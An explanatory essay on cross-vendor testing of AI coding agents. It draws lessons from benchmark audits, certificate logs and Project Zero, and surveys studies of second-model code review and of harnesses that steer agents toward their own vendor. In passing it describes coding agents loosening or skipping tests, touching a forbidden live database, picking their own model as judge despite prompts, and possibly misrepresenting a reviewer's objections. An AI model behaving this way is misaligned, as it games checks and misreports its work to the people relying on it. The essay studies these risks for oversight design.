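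Musk said that a company would also face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. This could make companies more careful, but Ehsan argues that it also gives them a reason to stay out of any voluntary scheme, since a company that never receives a warning has no written record of ignoring one. He adds that a tester could use a rival's answers to train a cheaper imitation of its model. That worry is less convincing for models already on sale, because any paying customer can collect answers, although the contract may forbid using them this way.

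Two days before Musk spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing instead that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access. They would examine how models behave and how the company responds to serious safety problems, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the idea.

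OpenAI could hardly let Anthropic's staff read its internal messages and inspect its next model. An evaluator that sells no competing model is less of a threat, so both companies would accept giving it employee-like access, which lets it see far more than a rival with API access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science behind their tests. Employee-like access doesn't solve either problem.

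### How well reciprocity explains the record

If rivals test each other because each expects something in return, they should prefer arrangements in which both are equally exposed. The 2025 exercise fits this well, since both companies consented, saw each other's findings in advance, and published on the same day. They did so even though Anthropic had by then restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. The timing also made it easier to be candid, because bad news about GPT-4o does less damage once GPT-5 is on sale.

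The evidence gives less support to the prediction that vendors will test selectively. A company interested only in embarrassing its competitor would not have published the SHADE-Arena result or reported that Claude follows standing instructions better than o3. But there has been only one jointly planned exercise, so we can't tell whether the companies would be as candid about a current product while competing for sales.

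Reciprocity is least able to explain why no second round has come to light, since two large companies that expect to deal with each other for years should find it easy to keep exchanging findings. One likely reason is that the findings were worth too little. OpenAI reported that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, which suggests that it already knew about many of them. The payoff model assumes that a finding is worth 5, and a private exchange stops being worthwhile below about 3.3. The stakes had also risen by 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* describes.

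The same article reports that OpenAI told investors Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by billions of dollars. OpenAI was clearly willing to attack its rival, but an accusation about accounting, unlike a published fault in Claude Code, gives customers no reason to distrust OpenAI's own products. This is consistent with mutual leniency, in which vendors avoid criticism that could also damage trust in their own products, though a single accounting dispute is weak evidence for it.

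## Suppliers that check one another in other technical markets

AI vendors may have formally tested each other only once, but competitors in some other technical markets routinely check one another. Makers of AI hardware inspect each other's benchmark results, browser makers police the companies that certify websites' identities, and a team at Google searches other companies' software for security flaws.

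### Benchmark results that rivals review

MLPerf is a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train AI models or run trained ones. The industry association MLCommons runs it. In June 2026 MLCommons listed 24 organizations with results in its latest training round, including AMD, Google and Nvidia, which all make AI chips.

Under a 2024 version of MLPerf's rules, all companies submit their results and code by the same deadline. For the next week, every submitter can read everything the others submitted, but the public cannot. Each company must review at least one other submission. The organizers rank submissions by number of results and pair neighbors in the ranking, so a company with many results usually reviews another with many.

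A reviewer who finds a fault files an objection that cites the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The objection names the company that raised it, and others can add their names. The accused company can concede and fix its code, or dispute the objection. If they can't settle it by discussion, the submitters vote, with one vote per company. A company that can't produce an acceptable fix has to withdraw the result or move it to the open division, which has looser rules. The sample schedule allows three weeks for this process, with the results published in the fourth.

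MLPerf lets companies vote on objections to their own results. Its rules call this a "balance of interests", reasoning that everyone on the committee is a competitor anyway. That is acceptable with 24 submitters, because the company whose result is challenged has only one vote in 24. If vendors A and B set up the same system for their coding agents, every contested vote would be a tie, so they would need an outside voter from the start. MLPerf breaks ties with a vote from a chair who has no submission in the round, or with a random number generator if no such chair will vote.

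Companies take part because they gain from correcting one another's inflated scores, which push honest competitors down a list that buyers read. A corrected score doesn't make anyone doubt that computers are safe to buy. In the payoff model, g is large and s is close to zero. The rules also limit r, because a company that wants revenge has to find a real violation in its critic's code.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviewers are, because the committee's deliberations are confidential and MLCommons deletes the private store of submissions once the next round is public or discontinued. One of the few disputes with a public record, a discussion among MLPerf participants after the August 2022 round, was about late submissions, not dishonest ones. Buyers therefore see the published results but not which companies had to correct theirs.

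If the reviewers miss a fault, any MLCommons member can still object to the published result, as long as correcting the fault would lower the score by more than 5%. At least four chairs screen the objection, and if they find it plausible, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

### Paid auditors and a fined advertisement

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) has run database benchmarks for much longer. Its members have included IBM, Oracle, Microsoft and HP. It uses a professional auditor in addition to scrutiny by rivals, at least for its main class of benchmarks.

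Under the council's policies (TPC (2024)), a company that wants to publish a result chooses a TPC-certified auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. This creates a conflict of interest, since a lenient auditor may get more work. The TPC's main protection against it is disclosure. On the day the company announces its result, it must file a report containing the auditor's letter, the source code and the configuration files. Other members then have 60 days to challenge any part of it. An auditor who approves a result that breaks the rules has to expect that a competitor's engineers will find the problem, and the council can revoke an auditor's certification.

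The accused company has seven days to answer a challenge in writing. If the answer doesn't satisfy the challenger, seven representatives of member companies hear both sides and make a recommendation to the full council, which votes on it. A result fails if its violations together change the score by more than 2%, or if the system doesn't work as the benchmark requires, whatever the effect on the score. The TPC then removes the result from the official list, and the company has to stop advertising it. Withdrawing the result early doesn't end the review, so a company can't use a false score for a few weeks and then avoid a ruling by withdrawing it.

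One weakness is that the auditor must keep a failed audit confidential unless the company agrees otherwise, so the public may never learn of the failure.

A 2009 dispute between IBM and Oracle shows how the rules work in practice. On 27 August Oracle began running an advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* claiming that its database on Sun computers was faster than a published IBM result. Oracle promised to release the figures on 14 October. IBM complained to the council, as iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads* reports. The council had no Oracle result on file that supported the claim. On 29 September it announced a reprimand and a fine, and ordered Oracle to stop running the advertisement (TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009)). eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in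 Ad* (2009) puts the fine at $10,000. iTnews is an Australian outlet, so its figure of $11,500 is presumably in Australian dollars.

The advertisement may well have been right. An official result, which Sun (2009) dated 3 November, put Oracle's database on Sun machines at about 7.6 million transactions a minute, against roughly 6.1 million for IBM's record. This was probably the result Oracle had promised. The council punished Oracle for making a claim that nobody could check. It could act in about a month because it didn't have to find out which system was faster.

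The fine was trivial compared with the tested system's $18 million price. The public reprimand probably hurt more. Such fines are rare. According to a news story quoted in Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009), the previous one was $5,000 against Microsoft in 2005. Fines may be rare because members usually obey the rules, or because they seldom complain about each other.

The TPC has less power over a company that stays outside its process. In 2020 Nvidia announced that its machines had run a TPC data-analysis benchmark up to 37 times faster than the previous record holder. Datanami's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports the council's objections that Nvidia had rewritten the queries, apparently reported only one of the three required measurements, and never filed an official result. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the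 TPC on a submission. The council took nearly seven months to publicly call the comparison invalid. Chris Elford, the official who explained the objections, worked at Intel, an Nvidia competitor. His points were specific enough for other engineers to check, which matters more when the critic works for a rival.

In such cases the TPC relies mostly on its ownership of the benchmark's name, which companies may use only with official results, according to its fair use guide. MLCommons is less strict and lets a company publish an unreviewed MLPerf score if it discloses that the score is unverified (*MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*).

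One TPC rule would be useful for coding agents. A member may publish a result for a competitor's product without permission, but only after 60 days of internal review, during which the competitor can object that the tester did not make a good-faith effort to get the best performance out of the product. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage test ran OpenAI's models in software that discarded their reasoning between turns. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have had the test repeated with suitable software before publication, and any claim about which model was more dangerous would have been more believable.

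### How a public log exposes a false certificate

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file stating that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular web address. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and accept a certificate from any of them. If a careless authority gives a criminal a certificate for the payment firm's address, browsers will accept the criminal's copy of the site, even if the firm has never dealt with that authority.

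For a long time the payment firm would have had no good way of finding out. Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers designed, solves this by making certificates public:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly final version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically a day.
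3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the finished certificate.
4. The browser looks for them when it connects. Chrome has required them for newly issued certificates since 2018.
5. The payment firm, or a monitoring service it hires, searches the logs for the firm's address. If it finds a certificate it never ordered, it asks the authority to revoke it and can report the authority to the browser makers.

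The system makes a secret error public but doesn't prevent it, so a criminal can still use the false certificate until somebody looks for it and finds it.

It also has to work when a log's operator is dishonest. The log computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains, called the root. Suppose a log holds four certificates with fingerprints h1 to h4. It computes h12 from h1 and h2, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only h4 and h12. Anyone can compute h3 from the certificate, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine h34 with h12, and check that the result matches the published root.

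The proof needs about log₂ n fingerprints for a log of n certificates, so two are enough for four certificates and 30 for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The operator can therefore add entries but can't remove one without being detected, a property that would be just as useful for session records. The operator could still show different logs to different people, which is one reason Chrome asks for timestamps from more than one operator.

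### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities and owned the Thawte brand. In September 2015 Google found in the public logs that Thawte had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said the certificate came from internal testing. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

In December 2015 Google also announced that it would stop trusting one of Symantec's root certificates, the master certificates from which all others derive their authority. In *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*, Sleevi (2015) says Google did this because Symantec itself had decided that the root would no longer follow the industry's rules, a more routine reason than punishment.

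The decisive case began outside Google, when a post on a public Mozilla discussion group pointed out suspicious Symantec certificates on 19 January 2017, according to 3DTested's *Google Details Plan To Distrust Symantec Certificates*. Some were for addresses whose owners had never asked for them, as Böck (2017) notes in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*. After two months of investigation, Google's Ryan Sleevi concluded that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates. CircleID (2017) reports this claim and Symantec's strong objection to it; Symantec put the number at 127.

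The two numbers differ because Symantec counted only certificates known to be wrong, while Google counted all those issued through partners whose checks it could no longer rely on, whether or not they were false. A vendor of coding agents would have the same argument with its critics. If its agent skipped tests in 500 sessions and three of the resulting changes broke something, the vendor will count the three failures, while a careful customer will count all 500 sessions.

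Google first proposed shortening the maximum life of the Symantec certificates that Chrome would accept, in steps, from 33 months to nine. Chrome would also stop recognizing Symantec's premium certificates as premium for at least a year (Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017)). After months of discussion on a public forum, the final plan went further. Symantec would move its customers to new infrastructure run by an independent partner, and Chrome would eventually reject all certificates from the old infrastructure (Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates* (2017)). By the time Google published the plan in September 2017, Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority (The SSL Store's *Official* (2017)).

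Chrome 66 rejected the certificates issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70 rejected the rest (gHacks' *Google*). Chrome 70 came out in October 2018, 21 months after the post on Mozilla's forum. The delay protected website owners, who had done nothing wrong but had to replace their certificates or see their sites stop working. In April 2018 Google was still telling them how to check whether they were affected (Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018)).

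Google's position was awkward because it was setting up its own certificate authority, which it announced in January 2017, the same month the case began. It also ran some of the public logs. Symantec complained that Google had singled it out although other authorities had made mistakes too. A browser maker that issues certificates can use security as an excuse to weaken a competitor, and good conduct in one case does not remove that risk.

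The complaint is less convincing as a criticism of this particular decision. Anyone could look up the certificates, and Mozilla, which sold none, examined the same evidence and adopted a similar timetable for Firefox. The customers went to DigiCert, not to Google. If Chrome had been the only browser, or if Google had kept its evidence to itself, there would be much less reason to believe it acted fairly.

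Browser makers do this work because false certificates harm their users, and people who lose money on a fake bank site may blame the browser. Browser makers also have an unusually strong sanction, because hardly anyone will pay for a certificate that Chrome rejects.

### Google's deadline for other companies' flaws

Since 2014, Google's Project Zero team has looked for security flaws in widely used software, including Microsoft's Windows, Apple's iOS and Google's own products. Its researchers generally work with the product and sometimes its source code, as any outsider could. They can't force a company to fix a flaw, but they can report it to the company privately and then publish the details on a date the company knows in advance.

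The company gets 90 days to repair a flaw. If Project Zero reports one on 1 March, the deadline is 30 May. If the company releases a repair on 20 April, Google publishes the technical details on 20 May, so that users have 30 days to install it. If there is no repair by 30 May, Google publishes the details that day, though a company that has almost finished can ask for up to 14 more days. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. In July 2025 Google added a trial rule under which it announces the company, the product and the deadline about a week after each report, but not the technical details.

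In February 2022, Google published repair figures for 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. Companies had fixed 351 of them, or 93%. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Over the whole period, Google took 44 days on average to fix its own flaws, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. The deadline probably helped, but its effect can't be measured because there is no comparable group of flaws reported without one. Google also compiled the figures itself, and they show it fixing flaws faster than its two main competitors.

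In the best-known dispute, in January 2015, Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft accused Google of putting a "gotcha" ahead of customers' safety. A month later Google introduced the 14-day extension, which would have covered this case. Microsoft retaliated in 2017, when its researchers found a serious flaw in Chrome, reported it privately, and later published a critique of how Google releases its repairs. Users of both companies' products benefited from such retaliation.

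A newer complaint comes from projects with few resources. In late 2025, volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a widely used video library, objected that Google was reporting flaws found by its AI tools and setting a deadline without offering money or a fix. A 90-day deadline is harder for a few volunteers to meet than for Microsoft. It would also be harder for a small vendor whose agent runs on another company's model, since the vendor may have to wait for its supplier before it can fix anything.

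Google pays for Project Zero partly because its customers use its services on other companies' devices, so someone who reads Gmail on an iPhone is exposed to flaws in the iPhone. The fixed deadline also helps because, if Google decided case by case when to publish a flaw, every publication would look like a move against a competitor. With one deadline for everyone, including its own teams, Google only has to show that it followed the rule.

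### Whether the same conditions hold for coding agents

In all of these markets, both sides can inspect the evidence, both know the rule beforehand, and the checker either suffers from the fault or can refuse the product. The payment firm could try to reproduce these three conditions.

The firm already has much of the evidence, because it owns the pull requests and session records from both agents. But vendor B can't see what A's agent did unless the firm shares those records, and a payment firm has good reasons not to show its code to suppliers. The firm could instead build a dummy refunds service, run both agents on the same 200 tasks, and let both vendors read all the records. This would resemble MLPerf's private review.

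Even then, B may be unable to reproduce what it saw, because A can change the model on its servers at any time. An MLPerf reviewer, by contrast, can point to a line of code that will be the same next month. An agent's faults are also often intermittent, so verifying a repair takes many runs, whereas checking a certificate takes a fraction of a second. Suppose A's agent touched the forbidden database in four of the 200 tasks, and A says it has fixed the problem. If the agent still failed 2% of the time, it would have about a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. Getting that chance below 5% takes 149 runs, which is most of another round of tests.

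A rule such as "no commands against the live database" is clear enough to put in a contract in advance, along with a deadline for the vendor's reply and a date on which the firm may share the finding with other customers. A rule about loosened tests is harder to write, because sometimes the test was wrong and the agent was right to change it. The Oracle case suggests a rule about claims instead. The firm could require each agent to list every change to an existing test in its closing message, and treat an unlisted change as a violation even if the change was justified. A reviewer could check for unlisted changes by comparing the message with the edited files.

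The firm also satisfies the last condition, since it loses money when refunds go wrong and it can stop using either agent. Having two vendors makes this easier, because the programmers who used A can move to B in days. But the firm has far less power than Chrome, since A would lose only a few hundred subscriptions, whereas Symantec lost nearly its whole market when browsers stopped accepting its certificates. GitHub would have more influence if it refused pull requests from agents that didn't meet a common standard. But GitHub also sells Copilot, so A could make the same complaint about it that Symantec made about Google. A's case would be stronger than Symantec's unless other platforms looked at the same evidence and reached the same decision.

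Vendor B has its own reason to watch A's work inside the firm. The two agents share a code base, so when A's agent loosens a test, B's agent may later build on the faulty code and be blamed for what breaks. Nuclear operators have a similar reason to review one another's plants, since an accident at one can hurt them all. Sharing a code base gives B a motive to tell the firm about the loosened test, but not to publish it, and B has no such motive where its agent isn't in use.

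## Whether a second vendor's model is a more independent reviewer

Because vendor B has a stake in the shared code base, the payment firm could ask B's model to review pull requests from A's agent, hoping it will catch what A's model missed. The independence of that review depends on what B's model has in common with A's agent.

A reviewer may share the author's conversation, model or commercial interest, and a firm can remove one of these without removing the others. A reviewer that has already read A's agent explaining why the fix works may believe the explanation before it looks at the code. A reviewer that uses the same model as the author may be misled by the same things. A company that sells both the agent and the review has an interest in not embarrassing itself.

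| Who reviews a change by A's agent | Same conversation | Same model | Same commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's agent, at the end of its session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A's reviewer, in a new session | No | Yes | Yes |
| B's model, called in by A's agent | Partly | No | Partly, since A's harness manages the review |
| B's reviewer, in a new session | No | No | No, B competes with A |
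| An independent body that runs A's model | No | Yes | No |

### What the reviewer already knows

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested several of these arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song then ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers. A program matched their findings to the planted errors.

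Claude reviewed each artifact both in the session where it wrote the artifact and in a fresh session. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a gap that could easily be chance. The two kinds of review also found largely the same errors. The comparison is imperfect because the original session also contained the user's request. A second review pass in the same conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session, so paying for a second review in the same session seems wasteful.

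A single misleading remark may distort an AI judge's verdict more than the rest of the conversation does. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a reorganized folder twice, once with such a remark and once without. Both times it confirmed that all 21 files had moved. But after the remark, it marked the requirement as unmet, based on an interpretation it called debatable, and scored the work at 45%.

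In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found similar effects when AI judges compared two pieces of code and only the wording of the prompt changed. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came when the prompt contained a distraction, and its accuracy at choosing the better of two sets of tests fell from 77% to 63%.

Switching to B's model doesn't remove this kind of dependence. If A's agent writes "fixed the rounding error, all tests pass" at the top of the pull request, B's model will read that before it reads the code. The payment firm can avoid this at no extra cost by sending B the programmer's original request and the edited files without A's closing message.

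### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Two models have correlated errors if they go wrong on the same items, or choose the same wrong answer, more often than chance would predict. One dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and has the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, random guessing would give 33%.

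On HELM, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to how often two models agreed when both were wrong. Accuracy mattered more. By the regression that Kim and colleagues report, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 76% if they came from the same company. The company had a larger effect among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared architecture nearly 8.

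The payment firm wants a capable reviewer, but capable models tend to make similar mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If A's and B's models both round refunds to the nearest cent, but the firm's contracts require rounding down, B's model will approve A's mistake.

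Answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from reviewing code, though. A reviewer is reading existing code and may notice a fault that it would have introduced if it had written the code itself. For review, the firm needs to know how many faults two reviewers catch between them.

### What a second review adds

Suppose one reviewer catches a share r1 of the errors and another catches r2. Let U be the share that at least one of them catches. Let J be their overlap, meaning the errors both catch divided by the errors either catches. Adding r1 and r2 counts the shared errors twice, so U = r1 + r2 − JU. Rearranged, this is

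U = (r1 + r2)/(1 + J)

If two reviewers each catch 40% of the errors and work independently, both catch the same 16%, so U is 64% and J is 0.25. In Song's data, J averaged 0.522 between two fresh Claude sessions and 0.412 between one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review. With the same 40% catch rate, those values give a U of 52.6% for the same-model pair and 56.7% for the mixed pair. Changing the model would therefore add about four points, but the mixed pair would still fall well short of the 64% expected from independent reviewers. This is only an illustration, because the reviewers in Song's experiment did not each catch 40%.

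The formula also explains why a list of faults that only B found is weak evidence for using B. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes a run in which Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same code and each found faults the other missed. The paper warns against attributing this to the difference between the models, because nobody had run one model twice for comparison and only one of the two models could execute the code. Two runs of one model also differ. Song's fresh Claude sessions shared only about half of their combined findings.

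Song did run the same-model comparison. All the reviewers in this table saw only the artifact, without the original request.

| Reviews combined | Planted errors matched |
| --- | --- |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| The same two, plus one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% |
| Two by GPT-5.4 (29 artifacts) | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 (same 29 artifacts) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

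The mixed pair's lead of 14 points over two Claude reviews is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5.4 alone also found more errors than Claude alone. Its single review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together.

Song's counts allow a rough estimate of how much the lower overlap contributed. Claude's three fresh runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. If the same-model pair consists of the runs with 56 and 37, its J is 0.453, and reducing that to 0.412 would raise the pair's total from 42.7% to only 43.9%. If the pair consists of the runs with 56 and 29, they overlapped less than Claude and GPT-5.4 did. Either way, nearly all of the 14 points comes from GPT-5.4 catching more errors rather than different ones.

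The last two rows of the table are a fairer comparison, because both pairs include GPT-5.4. The mixed pair leads by about four points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3. Song therefore says that the experiment does not separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the reviewer's capability.

Song also could not verify the records of Claude's same-model reviews, which lost the comparison. A Claude session transcribed those reviews into files without keeping the raw output, and Song discarded one run after an audit found 92% of its findings word for word in the script that had written the files. Language may also have lowered Claude's score in the first run, where 20 of its 30 reviews were in English but the matching program compared their words with Korean descriptions of the errors.

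The ten code artifacts are the most relevant to the payment firm, and Claude did better on them. Its fresh reviews had an F1 score of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same information and 37.2% when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. GPT-5.4's overall lead came mainly from the tutorials. Ten artifacts are too few to conclude that same-model review is better for code, but the results don't support the opposite claim either.

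### A different reviewer or a better one

If a different viewpoint were enough, cross-vendor review should help in both directions. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested both directions in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 (in Claude Code) and GPT-5.5 (in Codex CLI) each wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a finished program, which Xiang and colleagues scored with hidden tests.

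| Who wrote the draft | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 91.4% pass | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% pass | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, it repaired 26 that had failed and broke 5 that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired only 3 and broke 13. Xiang and colleagues note that this fits earlier research in which repairs helped most when a stronger model corrected a weaker one.

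Codex gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, while Claude's review of them added 18.1, so most of the benefit was available without a second vendor. The difference between the two reviewers is six problems out of 116, which could well be chance. Codex's self-review cost about $0.95 for each extra problem solved, compared with $1.40 for Claude's review.

The instructions may partly explain why Codex made Claude's drafts worse. Codex could leave a draft unchanged only by copying it out again, which gave it a chance to rewrite code that worked. An ordinary reviewer leaves comments that the author can ignore. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, also found that AI reviewers often reject correct code, and do so more often when the prompt asks them to explain the fault and fix it.

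Some of the repairs were also minor. In one that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude had only removed formatting marks that stopped the test program from reading Codex's answer. The problems were single-file puzzles, which have little in common with a multi-file change to a refunds module.

The payment firm can find out what works on its own code. It could plant faults in a copy of the refunds module, have A and B each review it twice in fresh sessions, and compare how many faults two reviews by A, two by B, and one by each catch. If the mixed pair beats both of the others, the difference between the models is useful. If two reviews by B do just as well, the firm has learned only that B is the better reviewer. The firm would need many faults to distinguish these results. Song had 145 for this comparison and got an interval 12 points wide, and halving that width would take nearly 600.

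### Whether models favor their own code

A model might also go easy on its own code because it recognizes the code or likes the style. Researchers call this self-preference. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, looked for it in short Python solutions. They showed a model two anonymous solutions to the same problem, one of them its own, and asked which was better. A model may prefer its own solution simply because it is better, so other models judged the same pairs for comparison.

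Across four pairings of models, Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of a model preferring its own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When the researchers removed comments, built-in descriptions and type labels from all the code and gave the variables neutral names, Claude's preference for its own work disappeared. Claude seems to have been favoring well-documented code, which it also did when neither solution was its own.

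The models were bad at recognizing their own work. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed them a single solution and asked whether they had written it, their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. However, most of the models were small or fast ones, and the solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines, whereas a frontier model reviewing a long pull request has more code to judge from.

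In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on general writing and question-answering tasks. They used pairs of answers that two other models had rated as about equally good. They measured each judge's self-preference as the rate at which it chose its own answer, whichever order the answers came in, minus a baseline, the rate at which it chose a preselected answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, or −23 points.

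Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. So a firm can't assume that A's reviewer will be lenient with A's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harder on its own answers than a neutral reviewer would be. It might be just as hard on its own code, but that is a guess, because only 3 of the 100 tasks involved code.

### How a harness can favor its vendor

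In these experiments the models did not know who had written what. In practice a coding agent may well know, and it also runs under instructions written by its vendor. *The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments that began after the instructor of a university class used Claude Code to build a council of models from five companies and noticed that it always made Claude the chairman.

The experiments tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex CLI, and collected about 3,600 decisions. In the first study, the agents graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned labels that named Claude, Codex, a human or no one as the author. The study found no meaningful home bias. Claude graded code about the same whether it was labeled as Claude's or Codex's. Codex slightly preferred code labeled as its own to code labeled as Claude's, and both agents gave their highest grades to code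 labeled as human-written.

The second study asked the agents to add an AI feature to a program, such as a function that summarizes text. The agents had to choose which company's programming interface the new code would call. When they could choose freely, Claude Code picked Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex picked OpenAI's essentially every time. The researchers then told each agent that the competitor's interface was better, citing invented performance figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic's in 88% of runs.

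In the third study, the agents designed evaluation systems for 30 high-stakes settings, such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute, and chose which model would judge. When the task listed no candidates, both agents nearly always appointed their own model. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Codex usually followed the recommendation, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time.

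The researchers then ran the same Claude model directly through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code around it. When the prompt recommended a competitor as judge, the model now chose itself only 7% of the time. When the prompt praised OpenAI's programming interface, the model chose Anthropic's 16% of the time, down from 88% in Claude Code. Since the model was the same, something in Claude Code must account for the difference.

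The cause is clearer for the choice of programming interface than for the choice of judge. Claude Code gives the model a list of skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs, and one covers building with Anthropic's interface. The model mentioned that skill in a record of its reasoning when it decided against OpenAI. The researchers found no equally clear record for the choice of judge. They suspect that Claude Code's general instructions remind the model that it is Claude, which is plausible but untested. They report this comparison only for Claude, so it doesn't show whether Codex CLI has a similar effect on GPT-5.3.

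For the payment firm, this bias matters more when an agent sets up a check than when it carries one out. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to add an AI check for suspicious refunds. Claude Code will probably write code that sends the refunds to Claude. If the programmer later asks it to add an automatic reviewer for pull requests, it may choose Claude again. The firm would then have one vendor checking its own work, though nobody at the firm chose this. To prevent this, the firm can choose the reviewer itself, run it through the API, and write its instructions.

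The reassuring result from the first study comes from 25 pieces of code and one version of each harness. It could also go out of date quickly, because a vendor can change a harness's instructions in any update.

### Cross-vendor review in products

GitHub already sells a form of cross-vendor review. In April 2026 it introduced Rubber Duck, which reviews the work of Copilot's command-line agent using a model from a different company than the agent's own model. At first, GPT-5.4 reviewed sessions that ran on Claude. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for sessions that run on GPT.

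GitHub tested the original pairing on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard problems from open-source projects. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. Sonnet's own score rose by a smaller percentage. On difficult problems, which span three or more files and normally take at least 70 steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer than alone.

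GitHub's announcement doesn't give results for Sonnet with a second Claude model as reviewer, or for GPT-5.4 working alone. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the gain came from having any second review, from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model than Sonnet, or from the two models tending to miss different errors. GitHub credits the different perspective, which would also be the best reason to buy a product that offers models from several companies.

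Rubber Duck is also less independent than the model it uses. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent usually decides when to ask for a review, though the user can also request one. The main agent hands over its plan or code, decides what to do with the critique, and summarizes it for the user. The reviewer can read the code base but can't edit files or run commands that change anything. If the main agent dismisses a valid objection and summarizes it badly, the user may never learn how serious it was. The payment firm would do better to send the reviewer's comments straight to a person, at whatever stage the review happens.

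Song notes that OpenAI has published a plug-in that lets people use Codex inside Claude Code to review code. In effect, OpenAI is offering to check a competitor's work, and only the customer sees the findings. This gives OpenAI a chance to impress Claude Code users without publishing anything that might provoke Anthropic.

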